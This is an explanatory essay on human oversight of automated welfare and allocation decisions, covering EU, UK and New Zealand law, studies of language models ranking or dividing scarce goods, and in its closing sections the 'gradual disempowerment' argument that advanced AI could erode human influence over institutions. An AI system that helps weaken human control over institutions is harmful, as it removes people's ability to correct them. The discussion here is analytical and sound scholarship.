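| No penalty for disagreeing | No | Polish clerks had to justify changes, and only changes |

Independent information may matter most, because the other three are of little use without it. The database fault corrupted the hotline's scores but left the original records intact, so workers could still see a family's history. A Polish clerk had met the person, but the questionnaire already included most of what she had learned. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that they could not vary any of the conditions at the hotline, so they can't say how much each contributed.

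They also suspect that experience helped, because the workers had learned to assess reports before the score was introduced. Someone hired later may never learn to read the records without it. If so, an office could catch errors well in its first years and gradually lose the ability, even though its rules on human review stayed the same.

The last condition needs qualifying, because accountability can improve decisions. In experiments that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, people who had to account for their performance showed less automation bias. The problem in Poland was that clerks had to give reasons only when they disagreed with the system. Hotline workers likewise needed a supervisor's approval to decline a "mandatory" case but not to accept one, yet they declined a third of these cases. A one-sided requirement evidently doesn't always stop people from disagreeing, though nobody knows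 how many more cases the workers would have declined without it.

The consequences of a mistake may matter as much as any form. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares six American systems, including Allegheny County's, and argues that the decisive question is who bears the harm from an error. In Michigan, claimants bore it when a fraud detection program for unemployment benefits falsely accused tens of thousands of people. Reversing this took nine years and a $20 million settlement. An official in such an agency has more to fear from paying a fraudster than from accusing an honest person, so she has less reason to question an accusation. The paper is a preprint, and its case studies don't isolate that effect.

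An agency that hands out grants could test most of this on its own staff. It would tell caseworkers that it occasionally adds invented applicants to their queues, and give some of those applicants an outdated payroll record like Marta's. It would randomly assign caseworkers either two or ten minutes per file, and require them to justify either every decision or only their overrides. The agency could then count how many outdated records each group caught and how many sound recommendations it reversed, and no real applicant would lose a grant because of the experiment.

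## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

Laws that require a person in the loop have to settle how much that person must do. Suppose the caseworker who refused Marta had the file open for thirty seconds, saw the score of 52 and confirmed it. The caseworker was allowed to override the score, but nothing on her screen gave her a reason to. If the law treats this as a human decision, Marta has the same rights as anyone else an office turns down. If the law treats it as automated, she may also be entitled to an explanation of the score and a review by a person, and the city may have had no right to decide that way.

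### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It forbids them unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Solely automated decisions about public benefits will usually need a law that authorises them.

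If "solely" were read literally, a single human click would take the city's decision outside Article 22. Regulators recognised this problem early. In 2019, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarised its own and European guidance. Under this guidance, reviewers must not routinely apply the system's recommendations. They must weigh each recommendation and have the authority and competence to go against it. Marta's caseworker had the authority, but she did not weigh the recommendation.

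In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reached a similar result by different reasoning. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant in Germany, whom the court calls OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her credit score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy in refusing to say which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

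The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) rejected that division of labour. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. The calculation was automated, and it affected OQ significantly because lenders drew strongly on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank that received a low score refused the loan in almost all cases. The automated decision was therefore made when SCHUFA calculated the score, whatever a bank employee did with the file afterwards. The judges also considered what would follow if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the bank could not have given her one because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

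If Marta's city bought its scores from a company and nearly always followed them, the company's calculation would probably count as the decision, however long the caseworker spent on the file. It is less clear how the ruling applies if the city calculates the score itself. The city's own score could still settle the result, but there would be less concern about Marta being left without an explanation, because the city would both hold the score and send the refusal.

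Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome rested on a factual finding about how banks behave. The court did not set a rate of agreement above which a decision counts as automated. Decisions by the Polish clerks, who rarely corrected a result, would probably count as automated, while those by the hotline workers in Allegheny County, who often rejected one, probably would not. The rate of agreement is a crude measure, though, because if the scores are correct, staff who check them carefully will agree with them as often as staff who don't check at all.

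The ruling also helps people whose benefits depend on a statute. Article 22 expressly guarantees three rights only where a decision rests on contract or consent: human intervention, a chance to give one's view and a right to contest the decision. A statute that authorises automated decisions must contain "suitable measures", and the court held that these include the same three rights. A state may therefore let software refuse Marta a rent grant, but she must be able to have a person reconsider the refusal.

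A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with explanations. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the customer must be able to understand which of his data the assessment used, and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell him how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the rerun that Stewart proposes. For Marta, one sentence would be enough: "The payroll database shows a wage, and without it you would have 67 points."

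A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. National law cannot give secrecy automatic priority. But the GDPR guarantees this explanation only for automated decisions, so the city has a motive to insist that its caseworker made the decision.

### Oversight by design in the EU's AI Act

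The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems before anyone uses them. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

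Neither article sets a minimum time per case, but a city that showed its caseworkers only a total for thirty seconds would struggle to argue that they could interpret it. Proving that they couldn't would not by itself get Marta her grant. Article 86 might help her more, because it entitles people to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them, even if an official made that decision.

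The list of high-risk uses covers systems that evaluate, for a public authority, who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care, as well as systems for granting, reducing or revoking those benefits. But the Act applies only to AI, which it defines as a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Its preamble excludes systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons". The table applies both tests to systems described earlier, as if all of them operated in the EU, though courts could read the wording differently.

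| System | High-risk use? | AI under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's points for rent grants | Yes | No, because people wrote every rule |
| Care hours in Arkansas | Yes | Probably not, for the same reason |
| South Africa's bank check | Yes | No, because it compares a total with a limit |
| Database matching in Telangana | Yes | Yes, if it learned from data how to weigh the clues |
| British liver score | Arguable | Arguable, because statisticians fitted the weights to patient data and then fixed them |
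| Food rankings in Pittsburgh | Not for a charity acting alone | Yes, because it learned each participant's weights |

Some of the systems that left people without care or money would therefore fall outside the Act. One argument for treating them more leniently is that anyone can inspect a rule that people have written down. But officials in Arkansas had such a rule and could not explain it, which weakens the argument. The GDPR applies whether or not software counts as AI, so Marta would have to rely on that older law.

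She would have to anyway for now, because the EU has postponed the start of the duties for these high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### The British test

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's circumstances or behaviour. Scoring Marta's income and arrears is a simple kind of profiling. Her caseworker added nothing to it, so the thirty seconds the caseworker spent would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

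That has fewer legal consequences than it would in the EU. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026), describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The city may let software refuse Marta if the city tells her about the decision and lets her make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. The rules are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. Software alone may make these only if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision meets a test of substantial public interest and is either authorised by law or necessary for a contract. A claimant whose disability benefit depends on medical evidence therefore has more protection than Marta.

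The Act does not define "meaningful". It lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A future minister could use this power to decide whether thirty-second confirmations count.

The same section contains a much looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". By that standard, Marta's refusal would not be entirely automated even if her caseworker had clicked without looking.

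Much will depend on the regulator, the ICO, which consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May (ICO, 2026). In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, with a statutory code to follow. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) of the draft cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Inside Privacy reports that the draft leaves out systems that only apply rules set by people. If the final version keeps this exclusion, Marta could lose even the safeguards, although a fixed table of points harmed her as much as a learned model would have.

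### New Zealand's one-day law

New Zealand's Parliament gave the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill both its first and third readings on 29 May 2026. The law lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system to "make any decision, exercise any power" under specified provisions, "with appropriate safeguards", according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). Previously, the law allowed only targeted automation. The new law took effect on 1 July, according to *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law*, by the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech.

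The official disclosure statement, the Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), defines an automated decision as one without "substantial human involvement". The statement doesn't give a measure of "substantial", but the ministry has less need than a European city to claim that an official decided, because it can approve software to act alone. It describes three uses:

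- At regular reviews, software continues a benefit if the recipient confirms her details, and suspends it if she doesn't reply.
- It processes some medical certificates when nothing has changed, and suspends benefits when a recipient fails to respond.
- It takes a child who turns 18 off the caregiver's benefit, unless the caregiver shows that the child is still studying and not financially independent.

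Recipients get at least 20 working days' notice where practicable. Staff have to look at certain cases first, for example when someone has declared no changes for three years.

The government's main reason for the law is efficiency. The minister, Louise Upston, said it would help deliver support "efficiently, consistently, and sustainably", and the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) says the law leaves eligibility unchanged. The ministry expects less work for front-line staff and better accuracy. It expects the wider package, together with an earlier law on reviews, to save NZ$158 million over five years. The ministry told reporters that the changes would not involve generative AI such as ChatGPT.

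Spending can fall without a change in eligibility if some money now goes to people who don't qualify. Some of the savings could also come from people who qualify but don't answer. The ministry attributes about NZ$20.5 million in savings to the rule on 18-year-olds. Under that rule, a caregiver who misses the letter loses the child's part of the benefit even if the child is still at school.

In *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival*, Menéndez March (2026), speaking for the opposition Green Party, called the law a deliberate choice to make help harder to get. He said a computer cannot judge whether the rules fit a family's situation, and cited Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated debts that people did not owe. The comparison is weak for the announced uses, which mostly act on a recipient's confirmation or failure to respond. It is stronger for the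 law's general power, which extends beyond those uses.

The Privacy Commissioner's office also had doubts about the general power, though it supported the broader safeguards. The ministry held no targeted consultation with Māori, who are overrepresented among welfare recipients. Crimp reports in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions* that Parliament debated the bill under urgency and so skipped the select committee stage, when the public can comment.

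Under one of the ministry's safeguards, if staff cannot remove or sufficiently reduce an unintended bias in an automated process, they must add substantial human involvement, and the decision then no longer counts as automated. The ministry relies on a person to make a biased process acceptable, without having to show that the person can correct the bias.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

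In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, criticizes this use of human oversight. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required meaningful human input. He finds two flaws in these policies.

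Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. Besides the evidence on automation bias, he cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust a system more even when it was wrong. He also thinks the task is badly conceived, because staff are asked to catch the mistakes of software that their agency adopted for predicting better than they do.

The other flaw is that a promised human check makes a bad system look safe and shifts the blame for it. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the suppliers bear more of the responsibility because they chose to put the system into use. Marta's council could likewise blame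 her caseworker by pointing out that the caseworker had the final say.

Green also criticises the Wisconsin ruling on risk scores in sentencing, which Rubel and colleagues cite with approval because the judge had reasons for the sentence that were independent of the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, since it can improve sentences only by changing some of them. Both views can be right, because a judge with independent reasons is responsible for the sentence even if the score was not worth consulting.

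### Proof before use

Green doesn't conclude that agencies should remove their overseers. He wants an agency to justify the whole arrangement before using it, in two stages.

First it would explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, would be off limits. For the rest, the answer would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests have shown the algorithm to be trustworthy:

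| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

If the plan includes human oversight, the agency would have to test that oversight, ideally on laypeople and then on the staff who will do the work, and keep monitoring it afterwards. In the second stage, the agency would publish the report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green's model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

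Deciding Marta's grant takes fairly little discretion, because her rent, income and arrears are facts. Her city would have had to test whether the points and the payroll data identified people in need. If they didn't, adding a caseworker would not have excused the city from repairing the data or showing that the caseworker could catch the errors. When the AI Act was still a proposal, Green found that no policy required such tests of people and algorithms together. The final Act requires public bodies to describe their oversight measures before they use most high-risk systems, but it doesn't expressly require them to show that overseers catch errors.

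The evidence gives more reason to think oversight can work than Green's conclusion suggests. He acknowledges that the Allegheny hotline workers overrode many faulty scores, and he leaves open whether oversight can be improved. One promising method is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the score. His tests could identify such methods, so this objection supports his first stage but casts doubt on his presumption that oversight will fail.

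A right to human review after a refusal can also let people present evidence, which routine oversight cannot. Green objects that such reviews burden people who have already been harmed, that they are slow, and that reviewers are bad at judging algorithms. The last objection doesn't apply to Marta, because if she brings her dismissal letter, the reviewer only has to check whether she still has the job. The EU and British rules that let her contest a decision are therefore valuable, even if nobody can make thirty seconds of routine checking meaningful.

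Green's burden of proof also favours existing practice. An office that cannot yet show that its software helps would normally keep leaving decisions to people, although nobody has tested their decisions to the same standard. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than officials. He answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still pursue other reforms. But in an emergency like the one in which South Africa set up its grant, an agency may have no time to test either option.

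Public approval can be superficial too. In Arkansas, a legislative body approved the emergency rule on care hours within a week of the court's ban. New Zealand's Parliament took a day to approve a general power to use automation, leaving the ministry to authorise each system. Green's scheme would have required evidence about each system before approval. It would also need a minimum period for people to read that evidence and object, because legislators can approve a report without reading it, just as a caseworker can confirm a score without checking it.

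## Language models asked to divide scarce goods

New Zealand's ministry said its benefit changes would not involve AI like ChatGPT, which runs on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. Unlike a table of points, a language model can read a caseworker's notes, compare two families and give a reason for choosing one of them. But the allocation rule it follows is much harder to identify.

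### A rule that nobody wrote down

Suppose Marta's city stops using points and asks a language model which of two applicants needs a rent grant more. The council gives the model a few sentences of instructions about hardship. What counts as hardship in a particular case then depends on what the model has learned, so Matthias's worry about learning machines applies here, though it hardly applied to the points. The ranking may also change if an official rephrases the question, or even if she repeats it.

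The model will give a reason if asked, but the reason is more text from the same program, and the fact given may not have affected the choice. Suppose the model picks another family over Marta "because they have two children". The city can delete the children from the file and ask again, which is the kind of rerun that Stewart proposes. If the model still picks that family, the children weren't decisive. One rerun is enough for a table of points, but the city would need many for a model whose answers vary. If the family wins seven runs out of ten with the children and six out of ten without them, the difference could easily be chance, and the city still wouldn't know whether the children mattered.

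### Ranking homeless households

St. Louis, Missouri, uses questionnaires to score how vulnerable homeless households are. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave several language models the answers people there had given between 2021 and 2024. They asked the models which household should come first in about 40% of the possible pairs, then combined the models' choices into a full ranking. The same model produced different rankings on different runs. The models also disagreed with one another and with the official scores, and they predicted caseworkers' decisions even less well than those scores did.

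A model's answers may differ from the official scores without being wrong, since critics say the main questionnaire is biased against some groups. A model that gives different answers on different runs is harder to excuse, because whether a family gets housing could then depend on which run the office used. In a simpler test with ten pairs of households, the models made much the same choices as lay people. An office that tried a few pairs and found the answers sensible could easily miss this inconsistency.

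In a follow-up, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured two kinds of inconsistency. Within a single run, a model may put household A above B, B above C and C above A. No order of the three fits all these answers, so the method that combines them has to break the circle somehow. For a long list, the measure of consistency is roughly

consistency = 1 − 4 × (share of all triples that form a circle)

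A model that chose at random between the two options in every pair would produce circles in a quarter of the triples and score 0. If 5% of triples form circles, the score is 0.8.

The other kind of inconsistency is variation between runs. A program that shuffled the households at the start of each run and answered every question from that order would never produce a circle, but its ranking would change from run to run. On data about homelessness and emergency departments, Llama had the fewest circles, while Qwen's rankings varied least between runs. An office that checked only one measure might therefore choose the wrong model for its purpose. Passing both tests wouldn't make a ranking fair, since a program that always ranked people alphabetically would pass both. Pokharel and colleagues accept that their measures can't detect a bias that a model applies consistently.

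### Whether a share is fair

A city would also want to know what idea of fairness a model applies. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 150 people from an earlier experiment. Both were asked to imagine being one of four people who had each received some of ten items, and to judge their own share. Neither the people nor the models divided the items themselves.

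In one example, you are one of four pirates dividing a treasure worth $236 to you, and you get a trophy and a jacket, together worth $73 to you. Your share is proportional because it is worth at least a quarter of the total, or $59. It is envy-free only if you wouldn't prefer another pirate's share, so it fails that test if one of them gets the bust, the diamond and the radio, which are worth $101 to you. Weaker standards allow near misses, such as a share that would be proportional if you had one more item.

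In the main comparison, seven models answered the same questions as the 150 people. Each model gave the same answer as the corresponding person between 55% and 67% of the time. People often disagreed with one another, so no model could have matched them all. Phi-4, the smallest of the seven, matched people most often, and the more advanced models did no better.

Most models were stricter than people. About half the time, people accepted shares that met only a weaker standard, whereas the advanced models almost never did. When a swap would have benefited both pirates, the models took it in more than 80% of cases and people in fewer than half. But a good number of people accepted swaps that helped someone else at their own expense, which most models never did.

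The form of the question mattered a great deal:

| | Called their share acceptable | Kept their share when offered a swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 63% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |

People are evidently sensitive to wording too. But a city that replaces a table of points with a language model gives up a method that produces the same result however an official phrases her question.

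Strictness also has a drawback, because there is often no envy-free way to allocate goods that can't be divided. If Marta and an equally poor neighbour apply for the last grant, one of them will envy the other whatever the city does. Han and colleagues warn that a strict model could block agreements that the people it represents would have accepted.

Their results are weaker evidence of how a model would act as a caseworker. The pirates' standards leave out need, merit and past disadvantage, while the liver score, the ration card and Marta's points all depend on need. Judging your own share is also a different task from choosing between two strangers.

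### Two agents and eight patients

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two agents, meaning language models set up to pursue a task over several steps, argue over how to divide scarce hospital care among eight invented patients. The hospital had three intensive care beds, two ventilators, three surgery slots and limited drugs and nursing hours, which was less than the patients needed. One agent received documents about an ethical theory. The other received either no theory or instructions to favour certain demographic groups over clinical need. After three rounds of proposals and criticism, each agent submitted a final allocation. The study ran 600 debates, one for each combination of 50 patient groups, six theories and two kinds of opponent.

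The table shows the final allocations of agents with five of the theories, when the opponent had no theory:

| Theory the agent received | Its aim | Worst-off patient's needs met | Inequality (0 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | greatest total benefit | 50% | 0.27 |
| Egalitarian | equality | 67% | 0.26 |
| Rawlsian | best result for the worst off | 67% | 0.30 |
| Prioritarian | extra weight for the disadvantaged | 74% | 0.23 |
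| Care ethics | attention to the vulnerable | 70% | 0.13 |

The Rawlsian agent did less for the worst-off patient than the prioritarian agent, and the egalitarian agent produced twice as much inequality as the care-ethics agent. A hospital that told a model which theory to follow could not assume that the allocation would reflect that theory's reasons.

The measurements are rough, though. A need counts as met if the patient gets any amount, so one hour of nursing scores the same as 20. The survival figures also look wrong. The paper describes drawing each patient's chance of survival evenly between 0 and 1. The total for eight patients should then average at most about four, but the paper reports averages above five.

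Chaki and colleagues argue that fairness can emerge from such debates even if neither agent is fair alone, and that biased agents moved towards fairness when criticised, but the shift was small. When a biased agent debated a Rawlsian one, the biased agent's final allocation met 6% of the worst-off patient's needs, while the Rawlsian agent's met 59%. The hospital would still have to choose between the two, and whoever made that choice would control the allocation.

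A few clear failures in an experiment like this are enough to show that instructions don't reliably produce the result they describe, but not how often a model would fail in a real hospital, where doctors know the patients. The experiment also used Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, and much stronger models have since been released. A newer model might follow a theory more faithfully, but a hospital would have to test that on its own cases.

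### Drafting, advising and deciding

Researchers describe more modest uses in public services. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) report in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* that North American governments are experimenting eagerly with AI, and that homelessness caseworkers have seen value in tools that summarise their notes. They did their own study with a large Canadian child-welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. They used a language model to search existing case notes for progress towards the goals in each family's plan, such as a parent learning to control his anger.

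The program could point out progress and gaps, but it missed developments that take a social worker's training to recognise, and those were what staff most wanted help with. Moon and colleagues conclude that language models should not replace caseworkers' decisions. Because the study involved only one agency, it can't show how many public bodies use language models, or whether any of them let a model decide who gets a benefit.

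Even a model that only summarises files can affect who gets help. If it leaves Marta's letter about losing her job out of its summary, a caseworker who reads only the summary will refuse her. Like the hotline workers in Allegheny County, caseworkers need access to the original records and enough time to read them. Flagging stalled cases also affects which families get a caseworker's attention, which is itself scarce.

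### Agents that bargain for people

Language models could also bargain on behalf of the people who want the goods. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine personal AI agents that negotiate with one another. If two agents want the same hotel room for their users, one might give it up in return for credits to spend on something its user cares about more. To make such bargaining fair, the researchers borrow an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Everyone starts with the same number of credits, and the agents bid for shared resources. The result is fair if it passes Dworkin's "envy test", which requires that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and remaining credits to their own.

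Suppose a city gives Vera and Omar 100 credits each to bid for home-care visits. Getting tomorrow's visit at 8 a.m. instead of 11 is worth 60 credits to Vera and 70 to Omar. If their agents know this, Omar gets 8 a.m. for 61 credits and Vera keeps all of hers. She wouldn't swap outcomes with him, because she would spend 61 credits on an earlier visit that is worth 60 to her.

Now suppose Omar's agent wrongly estimates that the earlier visit is worth only 40 credits to him, and Vera gets it for 41. Omar would gladly swap with her, but his agent, relying on the wrong figure, would not. Tomašev and colleagues apply the envy test to users, but also suggest an alternative that requires only that no agent would choose to swap. Under that version, the auction is fair even though Omar's agent misjudged what he wanted.

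With the good agent, Omar has a causal link to the outcome. If he had said that he didn't mind waiting, Vera would have had the early visit. If the poor agent bids 40 whatever he tells it, he has no such link, even though an agent acts in his name every day. (The participants in Pittsburgh, whose models voted for them, could at least inspect the models first.)

Omar also needs to find out what his agent has done. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to act too fast for people to supervise them in real time, and suggest that high bids might need extra approval. If Omar had to approve every bid, he would soon be clicking "confirm" like Marta's caseworker. He would probably have more control if the agent asked him only about the few things he had told it matter most, and let him read about the rest later and change his instructions.

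Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users, and concede that equal credits may not prevent this. When goods are scarce, a better deal for one person leaves less for others. The city could give everyone the same agent, but then any fault in it would affect everyone, and its supplier would influence every bid. The agents might also bargain harder than the people they represent. Omar might let Vera have the early visit if he knew she was in pain, but most of the models in the pirate experiment never gave anything up for another person.

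People without agents would need another way to take part, just as South Africans without smartphones needed another way to apply for the grant. Equal credits are also a strange starting point for home care, since one person may need four visits a day and another only one. The city would need an allocation rule to decide who gets extra credits.

### When institutions no longer need people

Even excellent agents would be of little use if the government could ignore the auction's results. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that advanced AI could weaken governments' reasons to respond to people at all. They say institutions now stay roughly in line with what people want because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because institutions depend on people's labour and cooperation. A state needs workers to tax, soldiers and clerks to carry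 out its orders, and a population that mostly obeys the law without being forced to.

If AI systems did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits. If they also replaced officials and police, fewer people would be in a position to refuse a bad order. Elections might continue, but the government could ignore voters with fewer consequences. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. Competition would be enough to bring this about, even if no AI system sought power, because governments and companies that kept people in these roles would fall behind those that did not.

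Kulveit and colleagues fear that this could end in the permanent loss of human influence, and possibly in extinction. A much smaller change would matter to Marta. Her city's caseworkers can complain, leak documents or strike, and its working residents' taxes fund the council. If the council needed neither the caseworkers nor those taxes, Marta could still vote, but she would have fewer allies with any leverage. Her grant decision might still be correct. Kulveit and colleagues stress that institutions can drift from people's interests even while each AI system follows its instructions, so an audit of the city's software might find nothing wrong.

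Paying everyone a share of the profits from AI would not necessarily help, because it would make people more dependent on a state that had less need of them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They also consider limits on what AI may do, but mostly as stopgaps, because the more burdensome a limit is, the stronger the incentive to evade it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome they fear.

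### Objections to the argument

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, sometimes before a technology has arrived. The lawsuits in Telangana and South Africa and the end of profiling in Poland's job centres support his argument. But these all relied on institutions that could still put pressure on a government, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that pressure to weaken.

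A forum post, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, disputes the economics. If wages disappeared, it argues, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earn. The people running the leading states and AI companies would also have strong reasons to avoid losing control, and they are few enough to coordinate. The post considers it far more likely that a small group would hold extreme power than that everyone would lose it, unless the AI systems have the wrong goals. This is a strong reply to the claim about humanity as a whole, but it offers little to Marta, who owns no capital. The post accepts that most people could lose influence this way.

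The post also argues that handing decisions to AI systems that serve people's interests could be an improvement, since human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent. The results might be better, but on Loi and Spielkamp's view they would not make up for a lack of accountability.

The most practical objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, but this holds only if people remain able to respond for as long as the problem lasts. Arkansas lost the data behind its care hours within a few years, so nobody could check the hours. A city that dismisses its caseworkers also loses the people who would have noticed that the software was failing.

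Dependence on labour can't be the whole reason states serve people. Governments spend heavily on pensioners, who mostly don't work, although pensioners vote and have working relatives. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, but it was already one before it found oil. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people have on institutions over time. A city could start by counting how often residents' objections change a rule for allocating public goods, and checking whether that happens less as software takes over the work.
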